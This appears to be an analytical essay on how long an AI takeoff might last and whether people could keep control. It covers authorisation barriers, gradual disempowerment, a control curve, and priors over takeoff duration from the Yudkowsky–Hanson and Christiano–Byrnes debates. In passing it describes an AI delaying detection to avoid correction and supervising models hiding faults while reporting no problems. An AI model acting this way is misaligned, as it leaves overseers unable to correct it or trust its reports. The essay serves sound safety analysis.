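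When useful hypotheses are very rare, *r* is close to zero and the chance is close to β. An agent with β = 0.9 therefore finds useful hypotheses at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1, however hard the problem is. Luuk also made each physical test take 100 times as long as a digital one. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

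These results follow largely from how Luuk built the simulation. The agent cannot invent a faster test, work out an answer by reasoning alone or build new discoveries out of old ones. Luuk acknowledges most of these gaps, notes that the simulation also leaves out competition between developers, and does not present it as a model of real AI systems.

People have the most influence over the fourth condition. In the digital setting, the β = 0.9 agent was 8.6 times as fast as the β = 0.1 agent. When Luuk added ten steps that needed outside authorisation, it was only 2.8 times as fast. A highly intelligent agent wastes little time on bad ideas, so waiting for permission takes up a larger share of its time. Luuk recommends making critical actions depend on something physical, such as a key, or on a second person's approval.

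One objection is that every complex system contains some flaw that leads to full control, and a superintelligent agent will find it. Luuk concedes that if so, such barriers are futile and only alignment is left. But the agent would have to find the flaw, gain the access to exploit it and act before the defenders did, and Luuk argues that each of these depends on the particular system. Another objection is that an agent could persuade people to let it through. Luuk replies that requiring separate approvals can stop one deceived employee from handing over everything. Luuk accepts that purely digital systems are an exception, because tests on them are fast and they may lack barriers. The Medicare portal was such a system, though a trivial one. Luuk also expects commercial pressure to gradually weaken barriers, because they slow down useful work.

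The bigger difficulty is Luuk's dividing line between fast and slow. A catastrophe that took two months to unfold would not count as fast, but it would still be over before Services Australia staff read the email about a breach that happened on the catastrophe's first day. To show that people would keep control, one has to show that a catastrophe would take longer than the response, not just longer than two weeks.

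### Losing control slowly

People could also lose control when they have plenty of time. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without a sudden jump in AI ability or any AI trying to seize power. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose bargaining power, and their votes and purchases count for less. Losses in one area then cause losses in another. For instance, a company that earns money without workers can spend some of it on influencing the law, which may then favour more automation.

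In this scenario, people might notice the problem early and understand it well, but they would fail to decide and act, because any company or country that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not. More time would help only if people used it to reach an agreement that also bound their competitors.

An optimist can reply that people would have decades to tax, regulate and negotiate, and that trustworthy AI could warn them and help them bargain. People are less likely to fail to respond over thirty years than over a week. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can sometimes work together to restrain a profitable industry, although replacing a group of chemicals probably cost far less than giving up automated labour would. The slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe is plausible enough that nobody should treat a long takeoff as safe, although they do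 not show that it is likely.

### Using AI to do the safety research

People might also keep control through a fast takeoff if the AI shares their goals from the start or does much of the safety work itself. Every major AI company plans to use AI in the second way, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview with Cotra. Once AI can do AI research, the companies would shift much of its labour from making AI smarter to working on alignment, defending against biological and computer attacks, and helping political institutions adapt and make better decisions.

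Cotra thinks there could be little time, perhaps a year or less, between the automation of AI research and superintelligence that people cannot control. She is uncertain, and also speaks of windows of two or six years. She is still fairly optimistic about trying to keep control. She argues that people have often used a technology to deal with problems it created. When criminals got cars, for example, the police got them too. In the same way, early AI systems could help people control the next generation, which could help with the one after that.

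She also gives reasons the plan might fail. People would have to rely on AI they do not yet trust in order to make AI trustworthy. No company has committed to spending a particular share of its AI labour on safety, and companies might find it irresistible to keep using that labour to get ahead of competitors.

Irving takes a similar but less hopeful view of the companies' methods. The companies train models to have good character, use models to help supervise other models, and watch closely for bad behaviour. He thinks the combination could work, but calls it "very dicey" because the companies have not tested any of it on a system beyond human level. If the first generation of supervising models has a hidden fault, it may pass it on to later models while reporting no problems.

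People would still need time even if AI were trustworthy, because they would first have to establish that they could trust it. Forethought argues that people cannot always leave hard decisions to later, better AI, because some problems arise and some opportunities close before that AI exists. Cotra would therefore start early on work that cannot be rushed.

### The control curve

The control curve, written C(T), gives the chance that people keep control if takeoff lasts for a time T. A simple version is

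C(T) = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × T / (T + τ)

Here *a* is the chance of keeping control when takeoff is too short for any response, and *b* is the chance when it is long enough that time is no longer the obstacle. When takeoff lasts as long as the response time, C(T) is halfway between them. The table uses invented values of *a* = 10%, *b* = 80% and τ = 1 year.

| Takeoff duration | 3 days | 1 month | 1 year | 10 years | 50 years |
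|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping control | 11% | 15% | 45% | 74% | 79% |

On a logarithmic scale of time, the curve looks like a stretched S. It is almost flat over days, because three days and six days are both too short for people to do much. It climbs over the months and years around τ and flattens again over decades. In this formula, the result depends only on the ratio of T to τ, so people gain as much from responding ten times faster as from a takeoff that lasts ten times longer.

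The curve could start above zero, because people might have aligned the AI in advance or put barriers like Luuk's around the most dangerous systems, and these would still work if nobody had time to react. It could also stay below 100%, because people can waste the time they have or lose control gradually. It could even fall in places, because a longer takeoff could give more groups the chance to build dangerous AI and, as Sarma argued, a fast takeoff spends less time in the clumsy intermediate stage.

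The mechanisms above are good reasons to think that the curve rises between days and years, and cases like the Medicare breach help show where it climbs. But the values of *a* and *b* and the steepness of the curve are judgments, because nobody has yet been through a takeoff of any length. If people need several rounds of correction instead of one, the curve stays low for longer and then climbs more sharply.

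The choice of τ is also partly a judgment, because it depends on which response is needed. Three weeks might be enough to contain one faulty system, while a treaty could take 13 years, more than 200 times as long. Response times may also change under pressure. Governments can act faster in an emergency than they did over a statistics portal, but an AI that wanted to avoid correction would try to delay detection.

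## Setting a prior over takeoff duration on a linear or a logarithmic scale

Since nobody knows how long takeoff will last, a forecaster who wants to use the control curve also needs a prior over the duration T. To set one, the forecaster picks the shortest and longest durations worth considering, *a* and *b*, and decides how to spread probability between them. (These letters stood for chances in the control curve, but here they are lengths of time.)

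The example below uses *a* = 1 day and *b* = 100 years, which excludes the shortest and longest durations in Bostrom's range. It also assumes that a takeoff happens.

### The linear-uniform prior

The linear-uniform prior gives every day between *a* and *b* the same probability. The chance that takeoff lasts less than some time *t* is then the share of the range that lies below *t*:

P(T < *t*) = (*t* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

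If the prior is uniform between one day and 100 years (36,525 days), the chance of a takeoff under a year is (365 − 1) / (36,525 − 1), or about 1%. Although this prior treats every day alike, it gives a 90% chance that takeoff will last more than a decade, because most of the days in a century come after the first ten years.

### The log-uniform prior

For the log-uniform prior, the chance of a takeoff shorter than *t* is again the share of the range below *t*, this time measured in logarithms:

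P(T < *t*) = (ln *t* − ln *a*) / (ln *b* − ln *a*) = ln(*t*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

Differentiating this gives the density, which is the probability per unit of time:

p(*t*) = 1 / (*t* ln(*b*/*a*))

If the prior is uniform on a logarithmic scale, the probability per day falls as the duration grows. A day at the one-month mark gets 12 times as much probability as a day at the one-year mark. But there are 12 times as many days between one and ten years as between one and ten months, so the two intervals have equal probability.

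If the prior is uniform on a logarithmic scale between the same bounds, one day and 100 years, the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year is ln 365 / ln 36,525 = 5.90 / 10.51, or about 56%.

### Why ignorance of the scale favours the logarithm

Suppose a forecaster finds a note saying that takeoff will last "between 1 and 10", with the unit torn off. A forecaster with no idea of the scale has no reason to think that the missing word is "years" rather than "days". The log-uniform prior respects this, because it gives 22% to 1–10 days, to 1–10 weeks, to 1–10 months and to 1–10 years. The linear-uniform prior gives 9% to 1–10 years and 0.025% to 1–10 days, so it already contains a strong opinion about the unit. (Merely converting known bounds from days to hours changes neither prior. The difference appears when the scale itself is unknown.)

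This requirement is enough to derive the log-uniform prior. It says that the probability of a duration between *t* and *kt* must be the same for every *t* within the bounds, whatever the ratio *k*. Differentiating with respect to *t* gives

*k* p(*kt*) = p(*t*)

so doubling the duration must halve the density, tripling it must cut the density to a third, and so on. Only a density of the form *c*/*t* behaves this way. The probabilities have to add up to 1, which makes *c* equal to 1/ln(*b*/*a*).

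A second argument for the logarithmic scale is that it gives the same answer whether the prior is set over takeoff's duration, T, or its speed, 1/T, meaning the share of takeoff that happens per day. Spreading probability evenly over duration gives a 1% chance of a takeoff under a year. Spreading it evenly over speed gives 99.7%. Half the probability then goes to takeoffs of between one and two days, because their speeds, from 1 down to ½, cover half the range. On a logarithmic scale, both approaches give 56%, because ln(1/T) = −ln T, so switching from duration to speed reverses the scale but leaves the spread even.

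Both arguments apply only if the forecaster doesn't know the order of magnitude of takeoff duration. If the forecaster knew that takeoff would last between two and four years, the choice of prior would matter little. The chance that it lasts under three years would be 50% on the linear prior and 58% on the logarithmic one.

### The example from 1 day to 100 years

| | Linear-uniform | Log-uniform |
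|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 1% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 years | 9% | 22% |
| 10 to 100 years | 90% | 22% |
| Median duration | 50 years | 191 days |
| Mean duration | 50 years | 9.5 years |

The 56% comes from counting factors of ten. There are 2.56 of them between a day and a year, and two between a year and a century, so the day-to-year part makes up 2.56/4.56 of the range.

On the linear prior the median and the mean are equal, but on the logarithmic prior the mean is 18 times the median. The logarithmic prior's median is √(*ab*), or 191 days, which is 191 times the shortest takeoff considered and 1/191 of the longest. Its mean is (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*), or 3,477 days. The mean is so much larger because takeoffs of more than ten years, which have only 22% of the probability, account for 90% of it.

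A forecaster who reports an "expected" takeoff of nine and a half years may give false comfort, because the same prior implies a 78% chance that takeoff will be shorter. The median isn't enough to calculate the chance of keeping control either, because that chance depends on the whole distribution.

### Yudkowsky's narrow target

The logarithmic scale entered the takeoff debate in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about AI on the blog they shared. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprint the exchange. ("Foom" is their word for an AI that suddenly improves itself to far beyond human ability.)

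In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky describes a man who put his odds of winning a new lottery at fifty-fifty, because "either I win or I don't". The man treated the two outcomes as equally likely, although only one combination of balls would make him win and millions would make him lose. Yudkowsky calls a statement like "you will lose" an "antiprediction", because it sounds like a bold prediction but only corrects the excessive probability the man gave to one combination.

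Yudkowsky thought people were mistaken to assume that takeoff will happen at a speed they can follow. On a logarithmic scale running from the Planck time, the shortest meaningful time in physics, to the age of the universe, he wrote, "there's nothing special about the timescale that 200 Hz humans happen to live on". (Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second.) A 2 GHz processor performs about 10¹⁵ operations one after another in a week, and about 10¹⁹ in a century. Yudkowsky considered the range between a week and a century a small part of the scale, so he thought an AI that took off at all would probably do so in less than a week or more than a century.

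A log-uniform prior over Yudkowsky's whole scale, which covers about 61 orders of magnitude, gives only 6% to durations between a week and a century. With bounds of 1 day and 100 years, the same prior gives that band 81%. The band's share of the full scale is small mainly because the scale is so wide, and much of the scale is irrelevant to computers. One step of a 2 GHz processor takes about 10³⁴ Planck times, so more than half of the 61 orders of magnitude are shorter than a single step. Yudkowsky called his argument "a pretty naive version of the timescale story". The lottery comparison is also incomplete. Lottery combinations deserve equal weight because we know how the machine picks its balls, but we know of no mechanism that gives each order of magnitude of takeoff duration an equal chance.

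Expecting a takeoff to last "less than a week or more than a century" does not by itself favour a fast one. Yudkowsky reached that conclusion by adding that a faster AI would overtake one that needed more than a century. Such competition can make a fast takeoff much more likely. If three projects each drew a duration independently from the log-uniform prior in the example, the chance that at least one would take less than a year would be 92%, compared with 56% for a single project. But real projects would not be independent. If self-improvement is hard, it will probably be hard for all of them, and extra competitors would then raise the chance of a fast takeoff much less.

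Yudkowsky also argued from how self-improvement works, comparing AI research with a bond in a post of 2 December 2008. An investor who spends the interest receives the same amount each year, while one who reinvests it gets exponential growth. Until now, human brains of roughly constant ability have improved technology, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be reinvesting its gains. He expected such a process either to stall or to accelerate violently. It would stall if it resembled a program that speeds up other programs, which might gain about 50% when run on itself and then improve no further. A gentle takeoff would require diminishing returns of just the right strength, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

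Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated this with the example of the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the same multiplication had come from the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. If each neutron leads on average to fewer than one more, the reaction dies out. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, but he sorts the possible futures of AI in the same way. Progress fizzles if each improvement leads to much less than one further improvement, and explodes if it leads to much more than one. People get "some chance to react" only when the number is slightly above 1.

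A commenter on the forum post *Why AI may not foom* summarized Yudkowsky as saying there is no a priori reason for a self-improving AI to improve at a rate people can react to. The post itself suggests a reason. An AI that has just matched the combined ability of the world's AI researchers should make discoveries about as fast as they do, which is a pace people can follow. Takeoff would then start at human speed, so that speed is not an arbitrary point on the scale. But Yudkowsky argued that it should be physically possible to run a brain a million times faster than a human one, so AI might not stay near human speed for long.

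*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. Such growth could still be too fast for people to keep up with, but it weakens the case that only a precise coincidence would produce anything between levelling off and reaching infinity.

### Hanson's reply from past transitions

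Hanson thought history was a better guide to takeoff duration than the width of a scale. He counted perhaps four times when growth suddenly became much faster: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the next speedup resembled these, it would take "a few years at most", and the world economy would then double every week to month.

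Hanson considered these events "relevantly similar" to the arrival of machine intelligence, because each was a speed-up in the growth of a whole system, and economists had spent decades testing ideas about such growth. He also doubted the feedback argument. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed each other up, yet the total usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Someone who picks two of these factors and ignores diminishing returns can get explosive growth from almost any equation. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes the world economy as having stayed in the middle case, slightly above 1, for many decades, which gives Hanson some support. If the range for that case is so narrow, it is odd that the best-studied example of reinvested growth has stayed within it.

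Hanson replied to the remark about Planck times that one cannot tell from the size of the scale how easily an AI could find a long series of powerful improvements. He guessed that going from unimportance to world domination would take about sixty doublings of capability, so doing it in a week would require a doubling about every three hours. Yudkowsky answered that people would first spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point, after which it would need to improve by only two to six orders of magnitude before it could build advanced nanotechnology.

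Yudkowsky mainly objected that none of the events on Hanson's list involved the new feedback loop. Farming and industry changed what people did, but nobody used them to redesign the human brain. Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the earlier pattern would not continue. Four events are also very few to extrapolate from, especially when the forecaster decides which events count. Yudkowsky's alternative comparisons number only two, the origin of life and the origin of human minds.

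Hanson has the stronger argument on the narrow point about Planck times, because the choice of a unit of measurement is not evidence of how hard AI research is. The dispute over feedback is empirical, and neither side could settle it in 2008.

Hanson expected the transition to take "a few years at most". Scott Alexander's retelling in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* instead has him expecting a gradual takeoff, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. That fits Hanson's view that many people would contribute many small improvements, but not his forecast of a quick transition. If "a few years at most" means under five, his forecast has a 5% chance under the linear-uniform prior in the example and a 71% chance under the log-uniform prior. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed over whether takeoff would last weeks or years, and both views are unlikely under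 the linear prior.

The gap between them could matter less for human control than it seems. Yudkowsky said his argument would survive a takeoff of two years. Hanson pointed out that if people could see the AI after one year, they might have a year left to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of. By this point they were arguing about how long people would take to notice the AI, the first part of the response time.

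### How the prior responds to evidence

The log-uniform prior would give the same 56% for the duration of anything else that a forecaster could place only between a day and a century, and the figure would change with the bounds, so it isn't a finding about AI. The choice of prior determines how much evidence a forecaster requires before taking a fast takeoff seriously.

On the linear prior, the odds against a takeoff lasting less than a year are about 99 to 1. Making the odds even would require evidence about 99 times as likely if takeoff will be fast as if it will be slow. Evidence that strong is rare for an event that has never happened. On the log-uniform prior, the odds are already close to even, so there is no presumption that takeoff will be slow.

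The log-uniform prior does not strongly favor a fast takeoff, either. Suppose a forecaster finds evidence that is ten times as likely if takeoff will last under a year as it is if takeoff will last longer. This raises the probability of a takeoff lasting under a year from 56% to 93% under the log-uniform prior, but only from 1% to 9% under the linear prior. Equally strong evidence for a longer takeoff would lower the log-uniform estimate from 56% to 11%.

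## Checking the prior: its limits, its scale and its alternatives

The log-uniform prior gave a 56% chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year, but that figure assumes that takeoff lasts between 1 day and 100 years. Nobody has measured either limit. The simplest check on the prior is to change these limits and recalculate.

### Moving the bounds

| Shortest takeoff | Longest takeoff | Under 1 year (log-uniform) | Under 1 year (linear-uniform) | Median (log-uniform) |
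|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100 years | 74% | 1.0% | 5 days |
| 1 day | 100 years | 56% | 1.0% | 191 days |
| 1 month | 100 years | 35% | 0.9% | 2.9 years |
| 3 months | 30 years | 29% | 2.5% | 2.7 years |

The prior gives each order of magnitude of duration an equal share of the probability, so lowering the shortest duration shifts probability toward fast takeoffs. With a lower bound of 1 minute, 41% of the probability goes to takeoffs shorter than a day. A forecaster who thinks that even a superhuman AI would need weeks to train its successor should raise the bound. Physical limits of this kind are the best grounds for choosing a lower bound.

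Under the linear-uniform prior, the estimate depends heavily on the upper bound for takeoff length but hardly at all on the lower one. Raising the upper bound from 100 to 1,000 years cuts the chance of a takeoff in under a year from 1% to 0.1% under this prior, and from 56% to 46% under the logarithmic one.

A forecaster who can't choose between the four rows can give each pair of bounds a 25% weight and average the results to get 49%. Averaging also makes the cutoffs less abrupt. Under a single pair of bounds, a 99-year takeoff is possible but a 101-year takeoff is impossible, which few people believe.

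### Why there have to be bounds

A log-uniform prior needs both a lower and an upper bound. Its density has the form *c*/*t*, so the total probability between *a* and *b* is *c* ln(*b*/*a*). This grows without limit as *b* goes to infinity or *a* goes to zero, so no positive value of *c* can bring the total to 1 if either bound is removed. The prior gives every order of magnitude the same probability, and without both bounds there are infinitely many orders of magnitude. Statisticians call the unbounded version an improper prior.

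The forecaster also can't rely on widening the bounds to reach a single answer. If the shortest takeoff is 10⁻ᵐ years and the longest is 10ⁿ years, the chance of a takeoff under a year is *m*/(*m* + *n*). As the bounds widen, this can approach any value from 0% to 100%, depending on how fast *m* grows relative to *n*.

Improper priors are still useful when evidence rules out the extremes. Suppose someone walks in on a play at a random moment and learns that it has been running for a time *s*. A play of total length T has a probability density of 1/T of being at that point, provided T is longer than *s*. Multiplying this by the prior 1/T and rescaling gives *s*/T², which adds up to 1. It implies an even chance that the play will end before it has run for twice as long as it already has. But nobody has yet observed a takeoff known to be under way, so the bounds have to come from somewhere else.

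### The cube factory

Under the principle of indifference, people assign equal probability to possibilities when they have no evidence favouring one over another. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed the problem with this by imagining a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot, and asking how likely it is that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less.

Spreading probability evenly over the length of the side gives 1/2. Spreading it evenly over the area of a face gives 1/4, because a cube with a side of half a foot has faces of 1/4 of a square foot. Spreading it evenly over volume gives 1/8. All three priors describe the same cubes, and someone who knows nothing about the factory has no reason to prefer one over the others.

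The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed looking for changes that leave the problem essentially the same, such as a change of units, and choosing a prior that those changes do not affect. Here that leads to the logarithmic scale. The logarithm of the area is twice the logarithm of the side, and the logarithm of the volume is three times it, so an even spread over one is an even spread over the others. If the smallest cube has a side of a tenth of a foot, the log-uniform prior gives 70% whether the forecaster measures length, area or volume. (In the original puzzle the range starts at zero, so the log-uniform prior would be improper.)

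A log-uniform prior gives consistent estimates only across quantities related by multiplication and powers. Suppose every takeoff includes six months for building and testing hardware, plus a further delay of unknown length. If the forecaster puts a log-uniform prior from 1 day to 100 years on the further delay, the takeoff has a 50% chance of lasting under a year. If the forecaster instead puts a log-uniform prior on the whole takeoff, over the same range of total lengths, the chance is 13%.

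Davidson's calculation of takeoff duration from the gap in effective compute is a more awkward example. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he put the gap between 1 and 9 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who knows only that range might spread probability evenly over the number of orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, crossing the gap takes between 2 and 18 years, with equal probability for each year, so a log-uniform prior over compute becomes a linear-uniform prior over time. That prior gives a 50% chance of a takeoff under ten years, while a log-uniform prior over the same durations gives 73%.

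A forecaster can use scale invariance to decide how to spread probability over a quantity whose scale is unknown, but not to choose the quantity. To test that choice, the forecaster can restate the question in other natural quantities and see whether the answer changes. If it does, they should put the prior on whatever they are ignorant about, perhaps the size of the gap or the strength of the feedback, and calculate the duration of takeoff from that.

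### If takeoff never happens

A prior that puts all its probability between 1 day and 100 years leaves none for the possibility of no takeoff. AI progress might stall below human level, or reach it and then slow down. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect something like this, so a forecaster who uses this prior has ruled out their view before looking at any evidence.

The remedy is to set aside a probability *q* for no takeoff and spread only the rest:

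P(takeoff happens and T < *t*) = (1 − *q*) × ln(*t*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

With bounds of 1 day and 100 years, setting aside 20% of the probability lowers the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year from 56% to 45%. Setting aside 50% lowers it to 28%.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson gave an initial weight of 10% to 20% to AGI being impossible. That doubt has since weakened. In February 2026, an article in *Nature* argued that the best current AI already counts as AGI. Toby Ord, who cites the article in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), would set the bar a little higher. Progress beyond AGI is easier to doubt. Ord thinks AI self-improvement is uniquely dangerous but "might not even work", according to the summary of a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Most of *q* should now represent a stall at around human level.

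Raising the upper bound is a poor substitute for *q*. The longest takeoff would have to last about 1,400 years to bring the chance of a takeoff under a year down to 45%, and more than three million years to bring it down to 28%. The dangers in a world without superintelligence would also differ from those in an extremely slow takeoff, so the forecaster should estimate the chance of keeping control in such a world separately instead of reading it off the control curve.

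### Christiano and Byrnes on AI revenue

In a 2023 shortform post on the forum LessWrong, Paul Christiano used a log-uniform prior to represent the fast-takeoff view, which he did not hold. He wanted to know what AI revenue implied about takeoff speed. On the slow view, he wrote, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view they will earn less, but how much less is unclear. He suggested spreading probability evenly over the six orders of magnitude from $10 million, for ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion.

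Christiano guessed that revenue from large, general systems would be about $1 billion in 2023. By that estimate, two of the six orders of magnitude had passed without a takeoff, which removed a third of the fast view's probability. Under the slow view, revenue was expected to pass $1 billion, so the odds should shift towards that view by a factor of 1 ÷ (2/3), or 3/2. At $100 billion the factor would be 3. Christiano complained that proponents of fast takeoff, Yudkowsky in particular, were not acknowledging this evidence.

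Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thought a fast takeoff was probable, replied that the prediction was not his. He did not count language models as early versions of AGI, so he could not infer how much they would earn from his belief in a fast takeoff. He compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which physicists cannot use on its own to work out how quickly tritium decays. They should not treat the law as implying a log-uniform distribution for the half-life, from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and then lose confidence in the law when the half-life is measured. To estimate revenue, Byrnes would look at what the systems do and how big their markets are. Translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry, and crude translation software had existed since the 1990s, so revenue of $1 billion should not have been surprising.

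Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must believe that weaker AI will not transform the world first. That belief implies a limit on how much weaker AI can earn, and he asked Byrnes what the limit was. If Byrnes had put all his probability on a limit between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, revenue would provide evidence only once it reached that range, but Christiano asked why anyone would be so sure of the range.

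Byrnes is right that a forecaster cannot count evidence against a view using a distribution its holders never accepted. Nearly all of the evidence here comes from the choice of scale. On a linear scale, $1 billion is only 0.01% of the way to $10 trillion, and passing it would hardly change the odds. But Christiano is right that the fast view excludes some outcomes and so can lose support before takeoff. He can use the log-uniform prior as his own model of an unstated view, provided he says so and changes it when a proponent gives a better one. Another participant noted that the passing of time without AGI favours the view that AGI is impossible just as much as the view that takeoff will be slow, which is easy to miss if the comparison omits the first view.

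Byrnes later gave a numerical estimate, so there is no need to invent a prior for his view. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that a future kind of AI will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent. Thirty researchers could do that in a year or less. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, where the same progress takes millions of person-years.

### Log-normal priors

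In a log-normal prior, the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. The forecaster chooses the median *m* and a spread σ, and the density is

p(*t*) = exp(−(ln *t* − ln *m*)² / 2σ²) / (*t*σ√(2π))

This prior needs no bounds, because the curve falls off fast enough on both sides for the total probability to be 1. Like the log-uniform prior, it also gives the same answer whether it is applied to duration or speed. Its drawback is its peak, which requires the forecaster to claim that some order of magnitude is more likely than the rest. Davidson made such a claim about the compute gap when he put the most weight near 4 orders of magnitude.

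Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive suggest that forecasters who give a full distribution tend to think in ratios. Ord found that these forecasts peak early and have a long right tail. Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had a median about 4 years away, with a 10% chance of less than 1 year and a 10% chance of more than 25. That range extends seven times as far above the median as below it in years, but the two sides are much closer as ratios, a factor of about 6 above and 4 below.

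Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, about 12 years away, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. A log-normal prior with the same median and lower end would put the upper end at only 48 years, so even a log-normal has too thin an upper tail to match his forecast. All of these forecasts are about arrival dates, and a person could reasonably be much more or much less certain about how long takeoff will last than about when it will start.

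### Mixtures

Ord argues for broad distributions mainly because well-informed people from different fields disagree about when transformative AI will come. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to think it very unlikely that their peers see things more clearly. He suggests mixing the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as a reasonable start. The same argument applies to takeoff duration, which Yudkowsky put at weeks and Hanson at years as early as 2008.

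A mixture gives each scenario or expert a weight and adds up the weighted probabilities. Christiano gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Suppose a forecaster gives a one-third weight to a scenario in which takeoff lasts between 1 week and 2 years, and two-thirds to one in which it lasts between 1 and 30 years, with a log-uniform prior within each. (The ranges are invented, and Christiano defined "fast" by economic output.) Takeoff has an 85% chance of finishing within a year in the fast scenario and no chance in the slow one, so the overall probability is one-third of 85%, or about 28%.

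Mixtures make it easier to see what people disagree about, because two forecasters can accept the same scenarios and argue only about the weights. The weights are also simple to update. If the forecaster then learns something three times as likely in the fast scenario as in the slow one, the fast scenario's weight rises from 33% to 60% and the chance of a takeoff under a year rises to 51%. But a mixture contains only the scenarios somebody thought of. Keeping a small weight on a wide log-uniform prior leaves some probability for the others.

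Ord also warns against using a broad distribution to justify planning for whichever outcome one prefers. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should not carry on as if it won't. Similarly, a government that sees a 28% chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year should not plan as if takeoff will be slower.

### Priors built from reference classes

Davidson's semi-informative priors use a small amount of outside evidence to choose the distribution. He asked when AGI would arrive, given only how much effort people had put in since 1956 and that they had not succeeded by the end of 2020. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with an unknown chance of success and assumes every value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). The rule gave a 20%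 chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejected the result because the rule gives a 1/2 chance of success on the first trial, so someone using it in 1956 would have given even odds of AGI within a year. He replaced the 2 in the rule's denominator with a number *N*, chosen by looking at comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. The chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures then becomes 1/(*n* + *N*). He favoured values of *N* between 100 and 1,000, and with *N* = 300 the chance of AGI by 2036 fell to 4%.

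Davidson's estimate also depended on how he counted trials, as in the cube factory. His central estimate was 4% when he counted them by calendar years, 8% by growth in total researcher-years, and 15% by growth in computing power. For the last two he used percentage increases instead of fixed amounts, because he did not know the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would take. He combined the three approaches with weights set by intuition, adding a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and got 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out evidence about how capable AI had become, which has since mattered far more than the prior. Ord's median of 2038 implies a chance by 2036 several times higher than Davidson's 8%.

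A forecaster could apply the same method to takeoff duration by asking how long comparable transitions took, perhaps with Hanson's four growth transitions as the reference class. Davidson's formula also gives a convenient distribution, which needs no bounds either. If trials are short, the chance of success within time *t* is close to *t*/(*t* + *m*), where *m* is the median.

The table compares the shapes, assuming that takeoff happens.

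| Prior over takeoff duration | Under 1 month | Under 1 year | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 1 day to 100 years (median 191 days) | 33% | 56% | 22% |
| Log-normal with the same median and 80% range | 29% | 58% | 18% |
| Log-normal, median 2 years, 80% range 0.2 to 20 years | 4% | 35% | 19% |
| Davidson's shape, median 2 years | 4% | 33% | 17% |
| Mixture, one-third fast and two-thirds slow | 11% | 28% | 22% |

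The prior's formula affects the estimate less than its median and spread do. The two priors with a median of 191 days differ by only 2 percentage points in the chance they give to a takeoff of under a year, and so do the two with a median of 2 years. Moving the median from 191 days to 2 years and narrowing the spread lowers that chance by more than 20 points. A forecaster needs evidence about AI to justify that change.

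## Narrowing the range with models of AI that improves AI

The feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion is one source of evidence about takeoff duration. Economists have long used equations to model how research effort turns into progress, and AI researchers have adapted them to the case where AI supplies the effort. In the resulting model, takeoff speed depends mostly on the exponent ε.

### The growth law

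The quantity that grows in the model is software efficiency, A, which is how much AI work a company gets from a fixed stock of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Toby Ord builds up the model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* from a 1995 equation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = *c* A^(1−β) E^λ

The left side is the rate at which software improves, E is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage gain from the same effort shrinks by a factor of 2^β.

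Once AI does all the research, effort depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into Jones's equation and combining the constants gives the growth law:

dA/dt = *c* A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

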